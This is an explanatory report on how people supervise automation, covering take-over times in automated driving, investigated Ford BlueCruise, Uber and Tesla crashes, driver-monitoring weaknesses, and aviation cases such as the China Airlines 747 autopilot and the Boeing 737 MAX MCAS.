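In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, young drivers who were talking on the phone in heavy traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for data with a long tail of slow responses, one driver in 20 would need more than 6 seconds, and about one in 60 would need more than the experiment's time budget of 7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 219 metres in 7 seconds. The real tail could be longer or shorter, because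 an experiment with a 7-second budget provides little data on drivers who need more than that.

Some drivers do not respond at all. They have no take-over time, so the studies left them out of their averages. If half of drivers responded to an alert in two seconds and the other half slept through it, the reported average would be two seconds.

Participants also knew that they were in an experiment about automated driving, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through more than one condition, which gave them practice. A second take-over is about a second faster than the first, so repeated trials lower the average time. The owner of a reliable car may go months without having to take over, so the first attempt is usually more relevant.

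Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. This could bias the results either way, because participants in a simulator are in no danger and may not hurry, but they are also more likely to be waiting for something to happen. Liang and colleagues report an average of only 1.14 seconds across 1,143 take-overs in real cars from four manufacturers. The drivers were probably trained testers watching for faults, so the short average may be due more to their readiness than to the difference between simulators and roads.

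Most of the averages also come from experiments in which the car issued a take-over request. A Level 2 driver whose car has missed an obstacle gets no such request. Level 2 drivers in the studies still took over faster on average than those at higher levels (2.14 seconds compared with 2.80). They had less time available and were less likely to be doing something else. A Level 2 driver who has picked up a phone on a real motorway loses that advantage.

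Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe. Their data are better suited to identifying what slows drivers down.

### Acting before understanding

Many drivers start braking or steering several seconds before they fully understand the situation. In one experiment, drivers had their hands on the wheel after about 1.5 seconds and scanned their mirrors after about 3 (Lu et al., 2017). Drivers who have been looking away from the road need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness, according to Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020).

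Take-over time is how long a driver takes to first act. Take-over quality is how well they then control the car, for example whether they brake smoothly, stay in their lane and keep clear of other traffic. Drivers can take over faster but control the car less well. In one experiment, drivers given 5 seconds to take over did so in 2.10 seconds on average, compared with 2.89 seconds for those given 7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues list this experiment among several in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

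Drivers can respond quickly and still be too late. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which a Level 2 system reached its limit in a bend. Drivers took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to get their hands onto the wheel. This is much faster than the average in the meta-analysis, but all 32 drivers crossed into the oncoming lane.

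Drivers' steering may take some time to settle after they take over. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 70 mph, and at certain points the automation switched off and left the person to drive for at least a minute. This happened every six minutes on one drive, and on another it happened when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds.

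The researchers divided the minute after each switch-off into five-second blocks. In the first ten seconds, drivers made few steering corrections. The number then rose sharply, the car wandered more within its lane, and both measures took around 35 to 40 seconds to settle. At 70 mph, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time. When the automation switched off because drivers were looking away, their eyes also moved erratically for up to 40 seconds. Drivers who could predict the switch-off kept their eyes more steadily on the road and regained control better.

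The drivers had some control of the car during those 40 seconds. They took over in the middle of a lane on a gently curving road with no immediate hazard, so they may have had little reason to steer at first. It is unclear how quickly their steering would have settled in an emergency. But a driver who has to swerve round something two or three seconds after taking over will have had much less time than these drivers needed to bring the car under steady control.

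### Seeing the obstacle and still hitting it

All these measurements assume that the driver realises they need to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the Volvo test-track study described earlier, which shows what happens when the driver does not.

The study consisted of three experiments with 106 drivers in all. Each driver spent half an hour supervising a car as it followed another round the track, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly. The car in front then swerved round an obstacle, either a balloon made to look like a stationary car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to avoid it. The obstacle had also been briefly visible in a bend, about 14 seconds before the car would reach it.

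In the first experiment, the car braked by itself. Only six of the 30 drivers steered away from the obstacle, and one was asleep. In the other two experiments, the car did nothing, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

The researchers had tried to prevent these crashes. All 76 drivers received reminders when they looked away from the road for too long. Sixteen of them also received written instructions stressing that they had to supervise the car, and five of those 16 crashed. The other 60 had half an hour of training, including a video explaining that the car would not detect obstacles in the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer. Sixteen of those 60 crashed.

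Half of the trained drivers also had reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of these 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without the reminders, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Seven of the nine who crashed had their hands on the wheel before they hit the obstacle. The reminders changed what drivers did with their eyes and hands, but there is no sign that the hands-on-wheel reminders prevented crashes.

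The drivers' explanations suggest why. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene. Several had expected the car to brake or steer because it had driven so well up to then. Across the two experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. Half an hour of faultless driving apparently had more influence than an explicit warning about what the car could not do.

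One visible failure was not enough to correct this either. For the 16 drivers with written instructions, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the rubbish bag, and six of them did not steer it back. Five of the 16 still hit the bag.

The crash rate on real roads may well be lower. Two test leaders sat in the car, one of them ready to intervene, and some drivers said afterwards that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. They may have been more willing to wait and see what the car would do than they would be on a motorway. But the result is still hard to dismiss, because these drivers were better instructed and more closely monitored than most car owners.

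A more recent experiment found a smaller delay in drivers who knew that the car would not help them. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), 48 people drove through a simulated town at 30 mph, sometimes manually and sometimes with a Level 2 system that let them take their hands off the wheel. The researchers told them that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. Eye-tracking glasses recorded when the drivers first looked at each hazard.

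| Hazard | First braking or steering when driving by hand | First braking or steering when supervising | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | 0.58 s before the hazard developed | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

Drivers looked at these hazards about equally early whether they were driving or supervising, but when supervising they acted between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds later. At 30 mph, that is 9 to 14 metres. When driving by hand, they often slowed down or moved over while a pedestrian was still approaching the road, but when supervising they tended to wait until the pedestrian stepped out.

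This fits Endsley and Kiris's finding that people who only supervise can see the facts without working out what they mean. Drivers may also have been reluctant to interrupt the automation for a hazard that might come to nothing, particularly as the researchers had asked them to keep it on as much as possible. The delay appeared in people who met a possible hazard about once a minute. It could easily be longer on a road where hazards are rarer and the car usually deals with them.

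Drivers may not notice that they have become slower. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a study at Macquarie University in Australia in which people travelled about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Those with automation rated their situation awareness higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards. This was true both for hazards they could anticipate, such as a vehicle with its indicators on, and for surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. Drivers who feel fully aware have little reason to put the phone down or check the road more often, so it is not safe to rely on them to report when they have lost track of what is happening on the road.

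### How much warning should a car give?

The designers of a Level 3 car have to choose how long to give a driver to take over before they know who will be driving or what that person will be doing. Experiments often use 7 seconds, and Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). At 70 mph, a car travels 219 metres in 7 seconds and 313 metres in 10. Regulators face much the same choice when they set minimum transition periods.

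Liang and colleagues found that researchers had recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the situation and on what they counted as a good outcome. They propose dividing the time budget into two parts:

time budget = take-over time + take-over buffer.

The buffer is the time a driver has left, after the first deliberate control action, to brake, change lane or settle down. In ten of the reviewed studies, the average take-over time was 2.65 seconds and the recommended budget left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. A driver would therefore get about 8.7 seconds in all, more than three times the average take-over time.

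The 6-second buffer may be too short, because in eight of the ten studies the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested, or a longer one. Finding that 7 seconds is better than 4 does not show that 7 is enough. One study tested four budgets from 3 to 15 seconds and recommended 15.

Too much warning can also cause problems. If a request comes long before there is any visible reason for it, the driver may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve as the time budget rises above what the driver needs, then worsen if it becomes unnecessarily long. They do not say exactly where the best point lies, and it probably varies a great deal. One study found that 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h, while another found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

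For this reason, Liang and colleagues favour a time budget that adapts to the driver. The car would estimate the take-over time from factors such as where the driver is looking, whether their hands are free and how heavy the traffic is, then add a buffer. Someone watching a film would get an earlier request to take over than someone watching the road. The estimate would have to be good especially for unusually slow drivers, some of whom may look ready, as the Volvo drivers who crashed would have.

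An adaptive budget also requires the car to detect the problem early enough. Map data can show a motorway exit minutes ahead, but the car's sensors have to find a stopped van. To give 8.7 seconds' warning at 70 mph, they would have to detect it from about 270 metres away. Zhang and colleagues therefore give longer-range sensors and hazard warnings between cars priority over further work on alert design.

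## What do investigated car crashes show about over-reliance?

Within nine days in 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stopped vehicles on motorways in the United States, much as in the example of the broken-down van. The crashes killed three people. Both cars were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways as long as they watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but has no power to regulate, published its findings in March 2026. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) is unusually detailed about attention because a camera in each car recorded where the driver seemed to be looking in the last five seconds before the crash.

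### The San Antonio crash

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford from San Antonio to Houston in the centre lane of Interstate 10. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the lane ahead. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda's driver had roughly four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas law presumes impairment. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the Honda. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph above the limit, and killed the Honda's driver.

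The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in the Ford driver's line of sight for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Seeing a distant car is easier than telling that it has stopped. At night in sparse traffic, the main clue is that the car looks larger as it gets closer. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, narrowly avoided the Honda by changing lanes faster than usual. An attentive driver could therefore avoid it, though perhaps without much time to spare.

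The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for a total of four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

Such short looks can be enough for someone who expects a hazard. The NTSB cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2019) in which half of the road scenes contained a hazard, and people detected hazards with 80 per cent accuracy from less than half a second of footage. In a 2022 experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, only 1 per cent of scenes contained a hazard, and people with similarly brief views missed 57 per cent of the hazards. A driver on a quiet motorway at night is much more like the people in the second experiment.

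The car failed to brake partly because Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. At high speed the sensors have to identify objects from far away, and they might mistake a road sign or bridge for a stopped car, making the car brake for no reason. Ford warned in the owner's manual that the cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph cut-off. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on but did not detect a hazard.

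### A timer that a glance could reset

BlueCruise's driver monitoring system uses a camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away from the road for five straight seconds, the system issues an alert, then more urgent ones, and finally slows the car. But in these cars, looking at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds normally restarted the five-second count.

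In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without ever receiving an alert. They would spend 96 per cent of the time looking away, and at 74.7 mph the car would travel 160 metres between glances.

The San Antonio driver never came close to the limit in his last five seconds, and the system classified him as attentive throughout. But he had received alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB calculates that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. To get top marks from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, a car has to detect when a driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count.

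A stricter timer would probably have warned him more often, but it might not have prevented the crash. When the second alert sounded, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and already in his line of sight. He apparently looked up long enough to stop the alert and then went back to the screen.

### The Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was using BlueCruise in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, travelling at 71 to 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in her lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Her car hit the Elantra and killed both men, one standing in the road and the other getting out of his car. Again, neither the car nor the driver braked or steered.

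This car's recorder kept two seconds of sensor data, which the recorder in the San Antonio car had failed to do.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 s | The monitoring system alerts the driver to look at the road |
| About 5 s | The Elantra comes into the line of sight, unless another car is in the way |
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | The sensors track a moving car, probably one that has just swerved round the Elantra |
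| 0.4 s | The sensors first detect the stopped Elantra, 15 metres ahead |
| 0.2 s or less | The software requests a collision warning |

Automatic emergency braking required a detection confidence of 5, the highest on a scale from 0 to 5. When the sensors finally detected the Elantra, the confidence was 0. The NTSB could not tell whether the driver received the collision warning, which came far too late to help.

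The monitoring system recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. But an image from two seconds before impact showed her holding a dark, rectangular object that resembled a phone, apparently at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators seated another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held there, first upright and then sideways. The system consistently classified him as looking through the windscreen. Its camera, on the steering column, captured his face but not the phone, which was in almost the same direction from him as the road.

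If she was looking at her phone, the system could not have detected it. Monitoring therefore failed in different ways in the two cars. In San Antonio, as far as anyone can tell, the camera measured the driver's gaze correctly, but the software applied a lenient rule. The Philadelphia measurement was probably wrong, and a stricter timer would not have helped.

### How much did alcohol and speed matter?

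The Philadelphia crash is much weaker evidence of over-reliance than the San Antonio crash, because the driver was drunk. The NTSB estimates from a hospital test that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis, although the test could not show how recently. Around 30 per cent of US road deaths occur in crashes involving alcohol impairment, so the same crash could plausibly have happened in a car without automation.

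The driver's speed also mattered a great deal. The road's curve and crest gave her a clear view of about 160 metres, which a car covers in 5 seconds at 71 mph, her actual speed, and in 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph limit. Stopping takes roughly 72 metres of hard braking from 71 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph. To stop before the Elantra, she therefore had to start braking within about 2.8 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds at the limit. The average take-over time in experiments is close to 2.8 seconds, so even many sober drivers would have braked too late to stop completely.

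Both figures assume that nothing blocked the view. The driver of a Hyundai Genesis ahead swerved round the stopped vehicles, then lost control and hit the barriers. The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra for part of the five seconds, but the recorded data did not go back far enough for the NTSB to find out. The swerve would also have been a strong warning to anyone watching the road.

Ford's design contributed to the excessive speed. The car could adjust its cruising speed to the speed limit, but BlueCruise also worked with this function off. Even with it on, a driver could set the car to exceed the limit by 20 mph, so it could have gone through the roadworks at 65 mph.

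### How investigators infer over-reliance

The NTSB defines over-reliance as using automation without supervising it properly, or in conditions it was not designed for. This definition describes behaviour, so investigators do not have to know how much a driver trusted the car. In San Antonio, the recorded glances would show poor monitoring even if there had been no crash. That partly answers Dekker and Hollnagel's objection that investigators infer complacency from the failure it is supposed to explain.

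The NTSB goes further and concludes that the drivers' distraction stemmed from over-reliance, meaning that they looked away at least partly because the car was driving. For San Antonio, it cites the driver's long looks at the screen, the earlier alerts and his familiarity with the system, as he had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. For Philadelphia, it cites an earlier alert and the way the driver held her phone, which it takes as a way of avoiding further alerts. She may simply have found that position comfortable.

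Neither set of evidence rules out that the driver would have done the same while steering by hand, since people look at maps and phones in ordinary cars too. Studies of many drivers strengthen the case for a causal link. According to the NTSB, several studies on real roads found that drivers use phones and screens more, and look away for longer, when a Level 2 system is on. These findings make the NTSB's explanation of the San Antonio crash plausible, but they cannot confirm the cause of a single crash.

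The San Antonio evidence also has gaps. Police saw no signs of intoxication, but there was no blood test. The NTSB could not get the records for the driver's second phone. A single image from two seconds before the crash shows his head resting on or near the headrest, with one eye apparently closed and the other partly open. He could have been blinking, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, but the image is hard to interpret.

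### Tempe and the first Autopilot crashes

The best-known earlier case involved a professional safety driver. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her previous movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

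With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to suppress hard braking for one second in this situation, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to intervene. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it, too late to do anything useful.

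The safety driver was relying on the software to drive, although Uber's engineers were relying on her to make up for its limits. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency. A few months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

Uber and Ford both held back automatic braking because they worried about false alarms. This makes the car less likely to brake unnecessarily, but leaves the driver to handle more of the real hazards. It is not obvious how dangerous false alarms are. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, ended an investigation into unexpected slowing because it found little demonstrated hazard. But that finding applies to the braking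 these Teslas already did, and a car that reacted to every doubtful object might brake far more often.

The NTSB had already been investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, since a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of the Williston trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone. The NTSB named over-reliance among the causes of every Level 2 crash it investigated before the two Ford cases.

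NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. NHTSA identified 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. Most drivers braked or steered late, or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver engagement were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more alerts, and NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked.

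### Where the Tesla investigations stand

By late 2026, attention had shifted to Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite the name, it is still Level 2.

The investigation closest to a recall is about whether FSD gives drivers enough warning. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an "engineering analysis" covering about 3.2 million cars. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this step typically comes before a recall. FSD relies on cameras, which fog or sun glare can blind. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether the software detects this and can "alert the driver with sufficient time to respond".

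At the time of the upgrade, NHTSA had reports of nine incidents that might involve this problem, one of them fatal, and was checking six more, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. NHTSA was still gathering evidence in July, when it asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Another investigation that began in 2025 concerns 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while driving themselves. NHTSA has also begun to examine Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal with which a person could take over, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

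The public knows little about the most recent deaths. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two cases in which a Tesla was stationary in a live traffic lane with driver assistance on, for reasons Tesla had redacted from the federal records. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths in similarly redacted records. Without the redacted details, nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can judge whether these drivers were inattentive or had no time to respond.

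A crash in Katy, Texas, shows that it can be misleading to assume drivers were inattentive. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street at more than 70 mph, went through the brick wall of a house and killed 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving (FSD) was on, and the crash drew national attention as a possible software failure. A month later, the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported the NTSB's finding that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode FSD.

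This driver did something drastic, whereas a complacent driver does too little because the car seems to be working well. He may, for example, have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. That would be an error in controlling the car rather than a failure to watch it, and a camera that kept his eyes on the road would not necessarily have prevented it.

### What crash reports leave out

NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes since July 2021. They must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian was involved. The 30-second window covers cases in which the system switched off just before impact. It also covers crashes like the one in Katy, if the driver overrode the system within those 30 seconds.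 The number of reports therefore doesn't show how many crashes over-reliance caused, or even how many the automation caused.

Many crashes never reach the database, because manufacturers can report only those they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted it. Ford's cars sent the company some data, but not whether an airbag had deployed.

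Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's share of the cars cannot explain a gap this large, because more than half of new cars from other major manufacturers can now steer and control their speed at the same time. Tesla's cars automatically send the company much more crash data, and 83 per cent of its reports came from that data, so a company that collects less can appear safer. Even Tesla's figures may be incomplete, since Electrek writes that NHTSA suspects Tesla of under-reporting crashes in poor visibility.

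Complete reporting would still not show how often supervision fails. For that, researchers would need to know

share of software failures that drivers do not correct = crashes ÷ (crashes + failures that drivers corrected).

Crash reports cover the automation failures that ended in a crash, but not those that drivers corrected. If drivers corrected 99 failures for every one that ended in a crash, the reports would include only the 1 per cent of cases in which they did not succeed. An investigator who reads only these reports will keep finding inattentive drivers, however rare they are.

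Crash reports also cannot show whether a driver is safer with the system on or off. That requires a crash rate per mile for each, on similar roads and in similar conditions. Drivers use these systems largely on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so comparing the crash rate with automation on to the rate for all driving makes automation look safer than it is. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report how many miles their cars drove with automation on, but NHTSA still does not require this.

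### Does partial automation prevent crashes overall?

Insurers' researchers have avoided some of these problems by comparing similar cars with and without a Level 2 system. The NTSB describes a 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, that covered Nissan Rogues from the 2017 to 2019 model years and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The comparison cars had crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking but could not steer and control their speed at the same time. After adjusting for other differences, such as headlight quality, the study found that the cars with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates. The institute's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined insurance claims and also found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

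Both organisations concluded that partial automation is a convenience rather than a safety feature, which does not mean that it is dangerous. The systems may have little effect on crashes, or over-reliance may cause some crashes while steady lane-keeping and following distances prevent about as many. The warning and braking features often sold with these systems do reduce crashes, so a car with all of them can be safer than an older car even if its Level 2 system contributes nothing.

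These studies could easily miss a real effect, because they compare cars that have the system with cars that don't, and owners use it only some of the time. Suppose drivers have it on for a tenth of their miles, and crashes would otherwise be spread evenly over all miles. Halving the risk while the system was on would lower the car's overall crash rate by only 5 per cent, and doubling the risk would raise it by 10 per cent. Ordinary differences between the people who buy each version of a car could hide changes of that size.

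The cars in Cicchino's study are also older than the Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and they required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Newer systems can steer for longer without help. The NTSB cites research from 2025 in which drivers did considerably more tasks unrelated to driving with a later system than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer. The net effect of hands-free systems could therefore be worse than the insurers' studies suggest, unless better automatic braking makes up for the drivers' lost attention.

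## When does software do harm before anyone can step in?

The drivers in San Antonio and Tempe had looked away from the road and might well have avoided their crashes by watching it. In other accidents, people were paying close attention and still could not stop the software in time. Software can keep people from stepping in effectively when it hides a problem until it is almost out of control, repeats an action that a person has just corrected, acts faster than anyone can work out what is wrong, or acts where nobody notices.

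### An autopilot that hid an engine failure

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. A 747 can fly safely on three engines, and the airline's manual did not class the failure as an emergency. Less than four minutes later, the aircraft rolled over and dived. The dive tore pieces off the tail and seriously injured two people before the captain regained control at about 9,500 feet.

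NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) explains how the autopilot contributed to the accident. The aircraft had less thrust on the right, so it tended to turn and roll that way. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but this autopilot could not move the rudder. It kept the wings level by turning the control wheel left, and had to turn it further as the aircraft slowed.

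| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | About 7° left | Almost level |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | Almost level |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | Almost level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | Banking 23° to the right |
| 10:14:50 | Captain disengages the autopilot | Banking 64° to the right, nose dropping |
| 10:15:23 | Under manual control | 10,000 feet lower, after rolling almost all the way round |

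Until the autopilot reached its limit, only the airspeed indicator looked badly wrong, and the captain concentrated on that and did not notice the control wheel. When the aircraft began to bank, he did not look at the attitude indicator, which shows the angle of the wings and was right beside the airspeed indicator. He disengaged the autopilot only to lower the nose faster, and took over an aircraft that was already far out of balance. He lost track of which way up it was, and his first corrections probably made things worse.

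Although it was past two in the morning in Taiwan, the NTSB found that the captain was alert to the situation as it developed. It named his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. His training had recommended disengaging the autopilot when the engine first lost power, which would have let him feel through the controls how much correction the aircraft needed.

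A pilot with better monitoring habits could almost certainly have prevented this accident. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, and both crews dealt with it and carried on.

### Norman's case for better feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman drew a different lesson from the same flight. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he argues that the fault lies in poor feedback rather than in automation itself. He asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. As the aircraft pulled to the right, the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct it more and more, whereas the autopilot made the same corrections silently.

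Norman thinks such automation is good enough to take over routine work, but not good enough to handle every abnormal situation or keep the crew informed as a colleague would. He thinks designers should make it either simpler or more intelligent. Designers tend to leave out feedback because the device works without it, and they see the need for it only when something fails.

Norman supports this with a 1987 incident in which an airliner was leaking fuel from one wing. The autopilot compensated for the growing imbalance, and neither pilot noticed that the control wheel had turned. The second officer then mentioned a fuel gauge reading he didn't understand, which prompted the captain to look around the cockpit and see the wheel.

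In another of Norman's cases, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The captain seldom answered the first officer's routine calls, so his silence seemed normal. Norman takes this as evidence that missing feedback can cause an accident without automation. The case also weakens his thought experiment, because a human colleague may fail to speak up too.

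The NTSB says the China Airlines crew had more than enough time to act, while Norman says they had too little, but they are timing different things. The crew had 3 minutes 40 seconds between the engine's loss of power and the captain taking over, but only 67 seconds of that came after the autopilot had reached its limit. Feedback would have let the crew use the time before that. An alert set to sound when the autopilot had turned the wheel halfway to its limit would have sounded by 10:13:10, when the wings were still almost level. This would have been at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain took over.

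That alert is easy to design after the accident but, as Norman acknowledges, it is hard to give useful feedback about unforeseen problems without overwhelming the crew with alarms. The control wheel had been turning in front of both crews, so making information available is not enough. When Norman took part in an informal simulator replay of the fuel leak, the second officer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the report of the original incident.

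Feedback of this kind also requires that the machine has measured the problem. The autopilot was making the corrections, so the system could have based an alert on their size. Uber's software in Tempe had likewise detected the pedestrian seconds before it determined that a collision was imminent. But a car that has missed a stopped van can at best show what it has detected, and the driver has to notice that the van is missing from the display.

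In a later essay about automated cars, Norman objects to rules that require a driver to be ready to take over. He says his 1989 paper argued that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent, but that paper puts much more weight on feedback. The two explanations are compatible, since a machine that doesn't show when it is having problems will seem more reliable than it is.

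### The 737 MAX pilots who kept correcting the software

The autopilot on the 747 stopped when the captain switched it off. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the nose down while a pilot was flying by hand, and do it again after the pilot corrected it.

MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilot could stop and reverse this with a thumb switch on the control wheel. But if the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again.

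On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high, which led the flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo each movement. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

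Each of the captain's corrections worked, but none removed the cause. To do that, the crew had to use two cut-out switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so the pilots had to work this out from the aircraft's behaviour. A different crew had done so the day before, on the same aircraft with the same fault, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit. They landed safely but did not record in the aircraft's log that they had used the switches.

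Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond quickly. A US congressional investigation reported in 2020 that federal guidance allowed pilots four seconds to respond to this kind of failure. It also reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, and had described the result as catastrophic. MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who responded after four seconds would have to undo about 1.1 degrees of movement. After ten seconds, the stabiliser would have moved the full 2.5 degrees.

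The assumption was also based on a simpler problem than the one the crews faced. In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the actual flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of these problems was real while holding the nose up.

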